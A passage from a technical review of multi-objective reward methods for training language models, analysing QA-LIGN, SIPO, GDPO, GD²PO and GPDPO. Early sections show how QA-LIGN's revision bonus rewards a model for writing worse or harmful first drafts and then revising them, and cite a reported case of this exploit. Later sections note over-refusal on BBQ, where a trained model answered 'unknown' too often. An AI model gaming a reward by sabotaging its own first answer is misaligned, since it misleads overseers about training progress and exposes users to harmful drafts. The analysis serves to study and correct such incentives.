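The bonus depends on $R$, which is a single number, so a revision can earn it while getting worse on one of the principles. Suppose a draft scores 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and 0.3 for harmlessness. The average is 0.43, but the harmlessness score caps the reward, so $R_1=0.30$. A revision that scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 has an average of 0.63, which is below its harmlessness score, so $R_2=0.63$. The revision earns a bonus of 3.33 even though its honesty score is half the draft's.

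A revision can also dominate the draft and earn nothing. If helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and honesty from 0.8 to 0.9 while harmlessness stays at 0.3, the cap keeps $R_2$ at 0.30. (The formula never gives a dominating answer a lower score, unlike some of the functions that Williams tested.)

### Why a worse draft can pay

The draft's own score is part of the total reward, which might seem to encourage good drafts. Collecting the terms shows otherwise:

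$$r=\begin{cases}11R_2-9R_1 & \text{if } R_2>R_1,\\ 2R_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a given revision, a better draft therefore lowers the reward until the draft scores as high as the revision, and has no effect beyond that. A perfect revision earns 2 after a perfect draft but 20 after the worst possible draft. Even a poor revision with a score of −0.6 earns 2.4 if the draft scored −1, which is more than two perfect answers earn.

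Normalising the rewards within the group keeps this ordering. Suppose all five responses to a prompt end in equally good revisions, with $R_2=0.6$:

| Draft score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 13.8 | +1.48 |
| −0.4 | 10.2 | +0.70 |
| 0.0 | 6.6 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | −0.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.25 |

The update makes the response with the worst draft more likely, and the policy generated that draft as part of the response.

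Training may still improve drafts for other reasons. The same model writes both answers, so learning to write safe revisions could carry over to drafts. A better draft may also lead to a better revision, but while the revision scores higher than the draft, adding a point to the draft's score raises the total only if it also adds more than 9/11 of a point to the revision's score.

Dineen and colleagues don't discuss this incentive. They acknowledge that the drafts still contained harmful content after 100 updates, and they expect longer training to remove it because the judge scores drafts as well as revisions. The formula gives little support for this. The harmful drafts could result from the incentive or from a short training run that started with an uncensored model. The cause is unknown because Dineen and colleagues don't report draft scores during training or test the reward without the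 bonus. The safety tests ignore the drafts, but a user who can read the whole response would see any harmful instructions in them.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) also rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer, and reports that the exploit of spoiling the first answer had occurred in the project's own code. The paper therefore compares first-answer accuracy at matched training steps and finds that this accuracy rose in every version of the method. QA-LIGN needs the same check. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar reward for answers that are either right or wrong. The revision reward is largest for correcting a wrong answer and zero for leaving a right answer unrevised.

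A smaller bonus would remove QA-LIGN's direct incentive to write a worse draft. If $\alpha$ replaces the multiplier of 10, the total for a successful revision is $(1+\alpha)R_2+(1-\alpha)R_1$, so a better draft raises the total whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. When the revision fails, a better draft would raise the total only if the penalty multiplier, which is 1 in the paper, were also smaller.

### What a componentwise bonus would cost

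A developer could instead pay the bonus only for Pareto improvements. One version, which Dineen and colleagues did not test, uses the change in each principle, $\Delta_i=s_i^{(2)}-s_i^{(1)}$:

$$B=\begin{cases}\dfrac{10}{3}\displaystyle\sum_i\Delta_i & \text{if every }\Delta_i\ge 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table applies both bonuses to four revisions of the draft above, which scored (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

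| Revision | Compared with the draft | QA-LIGN bonus | Componentwise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4, 0.7) | Incomparable | 3.33 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.8, 0.5) | Dominates | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| (0.5, 0.9, 0.3) | Dominates | 0 | 1.33 |
| (0.9, 0.79, 0.9) | Incomparable | 5.63 | 0 |

In the last row, a drop of 0.01 in honesty, which could easily be noise in the judge's grades, cancels the bonus despite large gains elsewhere. Applying the rule to all 40 dimensions would be far stricter, since a revision with an independent 80% chance of improving each one would improve them all about one time in 7,500. The base scores $R_1$ and $R_2$ would still give the policy something to learn from when no revision earns the bonus, but they don't account for trade-offs, just as before.

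Refusals are harder to handle because a good revision of a draft that complies with a harmful request will often refuse, and the judge may call that less helpful. Suppose the scores go from (0.7, 0.5, −0.6) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.9). The componentwise rule gives no reward for this change, even though safety training is supposed to teach it, while QA-LIGN gives a bonus of 12. A small tolerance, like the margin in Multi-Objective SPIBB, would handle noise but not a conflict like this one. The developer would have to decide that refusing a harmful request doesn't count as a loss of helpfulness, and write the questions accordingly.

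The componentwise rule also leaves an incentive to write a worse draft. If a revision dominates the draft, lowering all three of the draft's scores by 0.1 reduces $R_1$ by 0.1 but raises the bonus by 1. To remove this incentive, the draft needs its own baseline.

### Holding the first answer to the base model's standard

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, add such a baseline. They train models to follow principles that are given in each prompt and vary between prompts, such as being friendly or disclosing uncertainty. The model writes a first answer, then decides whether to keep it or to write a critique and a new answer. An AI judge compares the first answer with one from the frozen base model, which is the model before this training, and compares any revision with the first answer. The first comparison is meant to keep the model from writing worse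 first answers.

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, except that a failed revision costs only 0.3. Winning both comparisons adds another 2, and each of these terms has a weight of 0.2. The resulting rewards are:

| First answer against the base model's | Kept | Revision loses | Revision ties | Revision wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ties | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
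| Loses | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

The full reward also covers format, length and the final answer's rank among four responses to the prompt. Deliberately writing a bad first answer and then fixing it now earns 0, less than the 0.20 for writing a good answer and leaving it unchanged. The model still has some incentive to hold back on its first answer, because one that only just beats the base model's leaves more room for a winning revision. The large reward for winning twice also encourages revising, and the four models with reported revision rates revised 91% to 100% of their answers.

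As with MORLAIF's win rates, winning both comparisons doesn't show an improvement on every quality, because the judge gives one overall verdict on 8 to 15 principles. The reward also doesn't compare the revision directly with the base model's answer, though the evaluation does. Because pairwise verdicts can form cycles, winning both comparisons doesn't guarantee that the revision would beat that answer.

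Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles held out from training. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the trained models' final answers won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with base models given the same principles. They won 66.8% to 86.9% against base models instructed to critique and revise. In a validation sample, a majority of human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in about 85% of comparisons, while the AI judge preferred it in 91%.

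Part of the advantage came from revising more often. When the researchers counted only cases in which both methods revised, the win rate fell from 66.8% to 55.0% (±5.5 points) for Olmo-3-7B, but only from 86.9% to 82.9% for Tulu-3-8B. The main results cover final answers, so they don't show whether first answers kept their quality.

QA-LIGN also trained Tulu-3-8B with its own base model as the judge. The trained model won 89.2% of comparisons against the base model, compared with 94.7% when a stronger model was the judge and 78.2% before reinforcement learning. A model can therefore give itself useful feedback in this set-up, though the earlier stage had already trained it on examples from the larger GPT-4.1.

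Measuring outcomes separately can show a loss that an overall win rate would hide. BBQ is a test of social bias in which only some questions include the information needed to answer them. With principles in the prompt that discouraged stereotyping, accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 92.4% to 97.0% after training, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 48.8% to 5.4% because the trained model replied "unknown" too often. Neither the trained model nor its base model Pareto-dominates the other on these two measures.

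The legal results also depend heavily on the judge. The judge preferred Qwen3.8-27B's trained version to its base model in only 15.8% of comparisons on 12 legal principles, and in 48.7% on the full set of 53. Bell and colleagues left the legal results out of their main findings because they couldn't validate the judge for these tests. Human annotators, who saw answers from a different model, preferred that model's trained version.

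### When two qualities prefer different answers

A model can't worsen a baseline that was fixed before training. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed baselines in a method called SIPO. The method starts from datasets in which people compared two answers to a question on several qualities. If people preferred answer $a$ on one quality and answer $b$ on another, the pair has a preference conflict, and the answers are incomparable.

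Pairs in which each answer is better on a different quality are common. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, one answer is more helpful and the other more harmless in 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, which covers more general requests, the share of conflicting pairs is 11.86% when three qualities are compared and 17.94% when five are.

Conflicts weaken DPO because the two labels pull the policy in opposite directions. Let $z$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which grows as $a$ gains probability relative to $b$. If the first quality has weight $w$ and favours $a$, the combined loss and its slope are

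$$L=-w\log\sigma(z)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-z),\qquad \frac{dL}{dz}=\sigma(z)-w .$$

At the start of training, $z=0$ and $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12$. With equal weights the slope is zero, so the pair teaches the policy nothing. With $w=0.8$, the policy moves towards $a$ and stops when $\sigma(z)=0.8$. Without a conflict, the loss would keep falling as $z$ grew. (Li and colleagues describe the two losses as exact negatives of each other. They aren't, but their gradients do oppose each other.)

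The researchers measured the damage by training with two DPO methods on equally large subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs had a conflict. DPO soups trains one model per quality and averages their parameters, while MODPO adds one quality's reward difference to the other's DPO loss. With both methods, the Pareto front of the resulting policies moved downwards as conflicts increased. At 90%, the policies from DPO soups were close to the model before preference training. The decline was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for HelpSteer's correctness and verbosity.

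Conflicting pairs still carry some information. Policies trained with fewer of them covered a narrower range of trade-offs, and Li and colleagues suspect that the data had become less varied. Discarding every conflicting pair would also remove more than half of BeaverTails.

### Writing an answer that beats both

SIPO solves this by finding a third answer, $c$, that is better than both $a$ and $b$ on every quality. Li and colleagues call $c$ Pareto-optimal, but it only has to dominate $a$ and $b$ in the strict sense, and a better answer may exist. Training the policy to prefer $c$ to both creates no conflict between qualities, because $c$ is better on all of them.

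The method first trains one model per quality with ordinary DPO. It then combines these models' next-token predictions under six weightings, which gives six answers to each question. The models review and rewrite these answers, and both the original and the rewritten versions become candidates for $c$.

To select among the candidates, SIPO uses the models themselves as reward models. A DPO-trained model $\pi_i$ implies a reward for its quality,

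$$\hat r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{start}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for the prompt},$$

and the constant cancels when two answers share a prompt. (The paper's printed formula omits the denominator.) A candidate passes if it scores higher than both $a$ and $b$ according to the model for each quality and four mixtures of the two models. If several candidates pass, SIPO keeps the one with the highest average. If the mixtures' rewards were exact weighted sums, passing the two single-quality tests would guarantee passing the other four. Since the mixtures come from averaging parameters, they make the filter somewhat stricter.

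Li and colleagues obtained 2,102 selected answers from 2,500 conflicting pairs in BeaverTails (84%) and 369 from 582 in HelpSteer (63%). The filter itself probably contributes to these high pass rates. The average of $\log(\pi_i/\pi_{start})$ over samples from $\pi_i$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can't be negative, while the average over the starting model's samples can't be positive. The researchers had fine-tuned the starting model on the datasets' answers, so $a$ and $b$ should resemble its samples. The filter therefore tends to favour newly generated answers over $a$ and $b$, and some of this bias may be unrelated to quality.

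Separately released reward models provide a better check. On HelpSteer, the selected answers' average scores were higher than those of the better original by 6% for correctness and 27% for verbosity. On BeaverTails, the selected answers scored much higher for harmlessness, but their average helpfulness was 0.4 points below that of the answers people had preferred for helpfulness. So by these models' average scores, the BeaverTails answers did not beat both originals, even though they had passed SIPO's own test for doing so.

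### What SIPO's training achieved

The final training step still improved the policies. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the separate models on the new pairs, combined their predictions again and evaluated the results with the outside reward models. SIPO's Pareto front was well above those of four comparison methods on both datasets, and the paper reports average gains of 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness on BeaverTails. Helpfulness could rise even though the selected answers had a lower average helpfulness score, because each was also the preferred answer in a pair with a less helpful original.

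Replacing the filter with a random choice of the same number of candidates hurt performance more than skipping the rewriting. On HelpSteer, the policies trained without the filter performed worse than the untrained combination of models for some weightings. The filter therefore selects useful answers even if its scores are biased.

Another test replaced the conflicting pairs with pairs on which both qualities agreed. SIPO then brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than the untrained combination. If the gains on conflicting data had come only from extra training on the model's own best answers, they should have appeared here too. The result supports the researchers' view that the gains come from resolving conflicts.

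All the training experiments used two qualities, and finding a suitable $c$ gets harder as qualities are added. If a candidate is on average as good as $a$ and $b$ and the qualities are independent, its chance of beating both answers is 1/3 on one quality, 1/9 on two and 1/243 on five. Li and colleagues mention a looser alternative in which one new answer beats $a$ on the first quality and a separate one beats $b$ on the second. They expect this to work less well but haven't tested it.

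## GPDPO: comparing sampled answers with the group average and with each other

SIPO resolves a conflict between two answers by having a model write a third. Three related methods from 2026 use only the answers GRPO has already sampled. GDPO changes how several rewards combine into one advantage. GD²PO drops answers that beat the group average on one reward and fall below it on another. GPDPO searches the dropped answers for pairs in which one answer dominates the other.

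All three use the group average as the baseline. With several rewards, this is a vector of the group's mean on each reward, which is also the average result of picking one of the group's answers at random. Programs compute the rewards in nearly all the experiments, so the results provide little evidence about AI judges.

### Normalising each reward before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary GRPO loses information by adding up an answer's rewards before comparing them with the group average. Suppose two programmed checks each give 0 or 1, and the policy samples two answers per prompt. On one prompt the answers score (0, 0) and (0, 1), and on another they score (0, 0) and (1, 1). The better answer leads by one point on the first prompt and by two on the second. But GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation,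 which is also twice as large on the second prompt. The better answer therefore gets an advantage of 1 on both prompts, even though it passed only one check on the first and both on the second.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_n^i=\frac{r_n^i-\mu_i}{s_i},\qquad A_n=\sum_i w_i A_n^i .$$

Here $r_n^i$ is answer $n$'s score on reward $i$, $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that reward, and $w_i$ is a weight. With all weights set to 1, the two winners now get advantages of 1 and 2. (The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation.) A final step rescales all the advantages in the batch so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

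Summing first can also hide differences within a group. In the earlier example with scores of (5, 1), (3, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 1), the first two answers both had an advantage of 0.82. GDPO gives them 0.63 and 1.00, so the second answer, which dominates the group average, now has the larger advantage.

GDPO is still a scalarisation. Within a group it amounts to a weighted sum with weights $w_i/s_i$, so a dominating answer always gets the higher advantage, but the weights depend on which other answers the policy sampled. Conflicting rewards can also still cancel. If three answers score (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second reward is always one minus the first, so its advantages are the negatives of the first reward's, and with equal weights all three sums are zero. Liu, Dong and colleagues mention this group and write that GDPO would give its answers non-zero advantages, which is true for each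 reward taken alone but not for the equally weighted sum.

Slightly earlier, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had normalised each reward separately to stop rewards with a large spread from dominating training. But this gives a reward with hardly any spread as much influence as the others. For example, four answers that score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 on a reward get the same advantages as four that score 0, 0, 0 and 1. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues) lists this "low-variance amplification" as one of three faults of normalising within groups.

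*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GDPO ranks a less correct answer above a more correct one because of small differences on a format reward that is already near its maximum. The paper's method shrinks a reward's weight as its batch average approaches the maximum. This method had higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per configuration.

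### GDPO against GRPO and against the starting model

In the tool-calling experiments, a model has to choose a software tool and fill in its parameters. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with five runs per method, and rewarded correct calls and correct formatting. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.18% to 32.81% and correct formatting from 76.33% to 80.66%. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved on both measures. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also separate the two winners in the example above, but the model trained this way never produced the correct format in the final test.

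The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a set of competition problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Starting model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
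| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO dominates GRPO with all three models. It is incomparable with each starting model, because its responses are much shorter but its accuracy is lower, by nearly seven points for Qwen3-4B. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO dominates GRPO only with the smallest model. With each of the other two, its accuracy is slightly lower than GRPO's on two benchmarks.

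Changing the reward had a larger effect than changing the method. When Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. On all five benchmarks it was more accurate than the starting model and exceeded the limit less often, so it is a Pareto improvement on these ten measures. GRPO with the same reward still lost accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

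In a coding experiment with three rewards, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs than GRPO on all four benchmarks, but its pass rate was lower on two of them, by 0.3 and 0.1 points. In the SAW experiments described earlier, normalising first helped one model and hurt another, which is another reason not to expect a gain every time.

### Dropping answers that are incomparable with the average

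GDPO's advantages can cancel out when an answer is good on one reward and poor on another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, argue that such answers give a muddled training signal. Their hard filter drops any answer that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another, counting zeros as neutral.

The filter tests each answer for dominance against the group average. Because the standard deviation is positive, $A_n^i$ has the same sign as $r_n^i-\mu_i$. If no advantage is negative, the answer is at least as high as the average on every reward, so it either dominates the average or equals it. If no advantage is positive, the average dominates the answer or equals it. If some advantages are positive and some are negative, the two are incomparable. The filter therefore keeps exactly the answers that dominate the average, are dominated by it, or equal it.

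Every kept answer with a positive total advantage dominates every kept answer with a negative one, because the average lies between them and dominance is transitive. But an answer can pass the filter without dominating any answer in its group. If three answers score (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5), the average is about (2.67, 2.67). The first answer dominates the average but is incomparable with both others.

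GD²PO also multiplies a prompt's update by the share of its answers that pass the filter, on the reasoning that a prompt with few such answers provides weaker evidence. A softer version of the filter allows some disagreement. It keeps an answer if

$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_iA_n^i\right|}{\sum_i |w_iA_n^i|}>\tau ,$$

where the left-hand side is the fraction of the signal that survives cancellation. Liu, Liu and colleagues mostly set $\tau$ to 0.8. With two rewards of opposite sign, an answer then passes only if one weighted advantage is more than nine times as large as the other.

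The researchers tested both filters on API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, with five runs per method. With rewards for correctness and length, the hard filter was 1.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO on three models. The standard deviations across its runs were 1.6 to 5.0 points, so the gains could be due to chance. When the researchers added a format reward, the hard filter did worse than GDPO on the smallest model, while the softer filter was ahead on all three.

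A second experiment is closer to AI feedback because two learned reward models score the answers for usefulness and harmlessness. Policies trained with the hard filter scored higher than those trained with GDPO on both qualities, on all three prompt sets and with both starting models. The gains were modest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the filter raised the average score from 5.600 to 5.703, and GDPO reached 5.698 without the filter when it sampled eight answers per prompt instead of four. The same reward models provided the training rewards and the test scores, and the paper gives no margins of error for this task.

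### One group of four

The following hypothetical group uses the tool-calling rewards. The correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, depending on how well the call matches the reference in tool name, parameter names and parameter values. A score of 0 means the call earned half the available points. The length reward is the number of words of reasoning divided by 512, capped at 1. It therefore favours longer reasoning, unlike the limit in the mathematics experiments.

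The four answers score (3, 0.2), (2, 0.1), (0, 0.9) and (0, 0.4), and their average is (1.25, 0.4). The table shows the advantages before any rescaling across the batch.

| Answer | Difference from average | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: (3, 0.2) | (+1.75, −0.2) | +1.43 | +0.70 | Dropped |
| Second: (2, 0.1) | (+0.75, −0.3) | +0.41 | −0.40 | Dropped |
| Third: (0, 0.9) | (−1.25, +0.5) | −0.69 | +0.66 | Dropped |
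| Fourth: (0, 0.4) | (−1.25, 0) | −1.15 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

GRPO's updates depend mostly on correctness, because that reward has a much wider range than the other. GDPO gives both rewards equal influence, so it reinforces the third answer, a half-matching call with about 460 words of reasoning, almost as strongly as the perfect first answer. GDPO also makes the second answer less likely, even though it matches better than the third.

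GD²PO drops three of the four answers, and the softer filter would drop the same three. The fourth answer stays because it equals the group average on length and is below it on correctness. Since only one of the four answers passed the filter, GD²PO also scales the update down to a quarter. The policy therefore learns from this prompt only to avoid the fourth answer, even though the group contains a perfect one.

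Comparing the answers with each other gives more information. The first answer dominates the second because it scores higher on both rewards. The third dominates the fourth because it is equally correct and its reasoning is longer. The other four pairs are incomparable.

### Recovering pairs from the dropped answers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, keep GD²PO's update and add a preference loss for such pairs. Let $\mathcal G(x)$ be the group of answers to prompt $x$ and $\mathcal F(x)$ the answers that the hard filter drops. The pair set is

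$$\mathcal E(x)=\{(y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal G(x)^2:\ y_w\succ y_l \text{ and at least one of } y_w,y_l \text{ is in }\mathcal F(x)\}.$$

Here $y_w\succ y_l$ means that the reward vector of $y_w$ dominates that of $y_l$. Pairs of kept answers stay out, since GD²PO already trains on those answers. For each answer, GPDPO measures how far its probability has moved since the policy sampled it:

$$u_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y\mid x)} .$$

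Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that wrote the group. The loss for a pair is

$$\ell(y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\tilde u_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\tilde u_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big).$$

This loss resembles the DPO loss, but it averages over tokens and uses the latest sampling policy in place of the starting model. The tilde marks a stop-gradient that applies only to kept answers. $\tilde u$ always has the same value as $u$, but for a kept answer training treats it as a constant, so the pair loss can't change that answer's probability directly. GD²PO's own update trains the kept answer instead.

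Finally, GPDPO averages the loss over all pairs in the batch, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds it to the usual loss. Both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.1 in the main experiments. The method needs no new answers or scores, whereas SIPO has to generate and check new text. ParetoPO and POLPO, also from 2026, train directly on the dominance order.

In the group of four, the first pair makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The other pair makes the third answer more likely but does not affect the fourth, because the fourth passed the filter.

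The strength of each push hardly depends on the size of the reward difference. At the start of an update every $u$ is zero, so each pair pushes its two answers apart with a strength proportional to $\lambda\beta/2=0.005$. This strength barely changes during the update because $\beta$ is small and GPDPO resets the comparison after every round of sampling. A dropped answer that dominates one peer and loses to another therefore gets two pushes of similar strength, which largely offset each other in their effect on its probability. Because the loss is an average, each pair gets more weight in a batch with few pairs.

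### When dominance rewards only length

Both tool calls in the second recovered pair match only half of the reference, and API-Bank would mark both as wrong. The only difference is that one response has about 256 more words of reasoning. Dominance ranks the pair correctly given the rewards, but any faults in the rewards carry over to the ranking, and one of the rewards here is for length itself.

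Such pairs are common. Xu and colleagues counted the pairs available for recovery while a Qwen3-1.7B model trained with GD²PO on correctness and length:

| Type of pair | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better on correctness and length | 6,374 | 12% |
| Better on correctness, tied on length | 16,818 | 32% |
| Tied on correctness, better on length | 29,229 | 56% |
| All | 52,421 | 100% |

In more than half of the pairs, the preferred answer wins only because its reasoning is longer. The paper doesn't report how many of these pairs contain two correct calls, where favouring longer reasoning is less obviously harmful.

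A developer could apply the remedy from the GDPO experiments by giving the length reward only to fully correct calls. The four answers would then score (3, 0.2), (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The third and fourth would tie, so the doubtful pair would disappear. The first and second would dominate them. Xu and colleagues did not test this change.

### What the filter discards

The experiments on GD²PO already suggested that conflicting answers are useful. Liu, Liu and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt by how much of their signal remained after cancellation, then trained one model on the top half and another on the bottom half, which had the most conflict. The second model did nearly as well on API-Bank, reaching 60.67%, compared with 61.84% for the first and 61.57% for GDPO on all the answers.

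Xu and colleagues examined the filter more closely. Whether an answer passes depends on the other answers in its group. In the example, the first answer fails because its length score of 0.2 is below the average of 0.4. If the third answer had scored 0.1 for length instead of 0.9, the average would have been 0.2, and the first answer would have passed. This change would not affect the first answer's comparison with the second.

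To measure this, the researchers took partly trained models, sampled four answers to each of 128 prompts and kept those answers fixed while changing the rest of the group. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 answers flipped the filter's decision in 16.19% of cases with two rewards and 27.09% with three. Replacing the other answers while keeping the group size fixed had a smaller effect:

| Group size | Decisions that differed, two rewards | Decisions that differed, three rewards |
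|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.15% | 15.92% |
| 16 | 9.63% | 12.39% |
| 64 | 5.43% | 6.09% |

The figures for groups of 64 probably understate the effect. The researchers drew both sets of 63 peers from the same pool of 128 answers, so the two sets would share about half their peers.

They also looked at every answer the filter dropped during two full GD²PO training runs. The run with two rewards dropped 35,937 answers, about 9% of all those sampled, and 23.22% of the dropped answers matched the reference tool calls exactly. The run with three rewards dropped 58,689, about 14%, and 27.33% of those matched exactly. GD²PO therefore discarded thousands of correct answers, usually because some other reward was below average.

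With two rewards, 88.42% of dropped answers could be compared with at least one of their three peers, and with three rewards, 86.67% could. In the two-reward case, 13.63% of dropped answers only dominated peers, 43.83% were only dominated by peers, and 30.95% dominated some peers and were dominated by others. In the recovered pairs, dropped answers were therefore more often worse than their peers than better.

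### Results on API-Bank

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with each method, sampling four answers per prompt. The two-reward version used correctness and length, and the three-reward version added format. The table gives, in order, accuracy on API-Bank's 597 questions, the share of answers formatted correctly (only for the version that rewarded format), and the average length score.

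| Method | 1.7B, two rewards | 4B, two rewards | 1.7B, three rewards | 4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.47%, 0.9643 | 64.82%, 0.9898 | 59.80%, 98.99%, 0.9519 | 64.15%, 98.99%, 0.9874 |
| GDPO | 60.97%, 0.9875 | 65.49%, 0.9978 | 61.14%, 100%, 0.9608 | 62.31%, 99.83%, 0.9976 |
| GD²PO | 62.48%, 0.9793 | 64.66%, 0.9987 | 62.48%, 100%, 0.9756 | 63.32%, 100%, 0.9967 |
| GPDPO | 64.99%, 0.9812 | 66.00%, 0.9995 | 63.32%, 99.66%, 0.9760 | 65.33%, 100%, 0.9839 |

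GPDPO has the highest accuracy in every column and the highest sum of the measures, which the paper uses as its overall score. In its twelve comparisons with other methods, it dominates in six and is incomparable in six. With the 4B model and three rewards, it dominates none of the three other methods, because its length score is the lowest. Its losses on length and format are small, and a developer who cares mainly about correct tool calls would ignore them.

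The evidence for the accuracy gains is thin. Each figure comes from one training run and one evaluation. GPDPO's lead over the next-best method ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 points, or 3 to 15 of the 597 questions. At 65% accuracy, sampling alone produces a standard error of about two points. Methods tested on the same questions share some of that error, but training runs also differ by chance, as the spreads in the GD²PO experiments show. GPDPO's lead in all four settings is encouraging, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

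### Which parts of GPDPO matter

Xu and colleagues tested four altered versions on the 1.7B model with two rewards:

| Version | Correct answers out of 597 | Accuracy | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD²PO, no recovered pairs | 373 | 62.48% | 0.9793 |
| Full GPDPO | 388 | 64.99% | 0.9812 |
| Strict dominance | 379 | 63.48% | 0.9650 |
| Ordering by one combined score | 369 | 61.81% | 0.9675 |
| Fixed reference | 375 | 62.81% | 0.9767 |
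| Adjusted advantages | 381 | 63.82% | 0.9762 |

The **strict dominance** version uses a pair only if one answer is better on both rewards. It lost 1.51 points, and the researchers conclude that pairs with ties are useful. But this rule removes both the pairs that differ only in correctness and those that differ only in length. The paper doesn't include a version that removes only the length pairs, which would show whether they help or hurt accuracy.

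One variant prefers the answer with the higher combined reward in each pair, so pairs in which neither answer dominates the other also produce preferences. Its accuracy was slightly below GD²PO's. The extra pairs alone brought no gain, which is the most direct evidence that the dominance condition matters.

The fixed-reference version measures changes in probability from the initial policy instead of the latest sampling policy. It answered only two more questions correctly than GD²PO. The researchers also raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 32 and lowered $\lambda$ to keep the initial push the same. With $\beta=32$, a lead of 0.1 in $u$ for the preferred answer cuts the push to about 8% of its initial strength, whereas with $\beta=0.1$ the push would hardly change. The lower accuracy could come from the reference, the faster weakening of the push or both.

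The adjusted-advantages version uses the recovered pairs to change the answers' advantages instead of adding a preference loss. It beat GD²PO by eight questions and trailed full GPDPO by seven. Changing the advantages and adding a preference loss may have similar effects in practice, because the loss puts a nearly constant push on each answer, which works much like an advantage.

Doubling $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered accuracy by 1.84 points, more than strict dominance or adjusted advantages did. The fixed reference lowered it by 2.18 points, and ordering by one combined score lowered it by 3.18. Accuracy was 63.82% with $\lambda=0.05$, 64.66% with 0.15 and 63.15% with 0.2, all higher than GD²PO's. The ablations come from single runs, so only the general pattern deserves much weight.

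### More rewards and AI judges

Xu and colleagues tested GPDPO on one kind of task, with models of at most 4 billion parameters and no more than three rewards, all computed by programs. They name the small number of rewards as a limitation. Answers often tie on programmed rewards, and in the two-reward run 88% of the recovered pairs tied on one reward. Finely graded scores from an AI judge would break most of those ties, sometimes against the answer that was ahead on the other reward. Those pairs would become incomparable, even if the difference were only noise in the judge's score.

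Having many judges would be a bigger problem. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be above or below the group average on each reward, independently and without ties. The hard filter then keeps half of all answers with two rewards, a quarter with three, and one in 128 with eight, as in SPARD. Comparable pairs of answers are just as rare, as calculated earlier, so in a group of four a dropped answer has less than a 3% chance of being comparable with any peer. GPDPO could recover something from nearly nine in ten dropped answers in the tool-calling experiments, but with eight rewards and these assumptions it could recover almost nothing. Positively correlated scores or coarse grades would make more pairs comparable.

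## ParetoPO and POLPO: training on the order itself

GPDPO recovers some dominance pairs, but most of its update still comes from summed advantages. Two other methods from 2026 rely much more heavily on the dominance order. ParetoPO sorts a group of answers into layers and gives higher advantages to better layers. POLPO treats each dominance relation as a known fact about an otherwise unknown ranking, and trains the policy to make all of these facts jointly likely. The experiments for both methods use programmed rewards and no AI judges.

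The three programs from the discussion of incomparability show how the methods differ. Program 1 has test results (1, 1, 0), program 2 has (0, 0, 1) and program 3 has (1, 0, 0). Program 1 dominates program 3, and program 2 is incomparable with both.

### Sorting answers into layers

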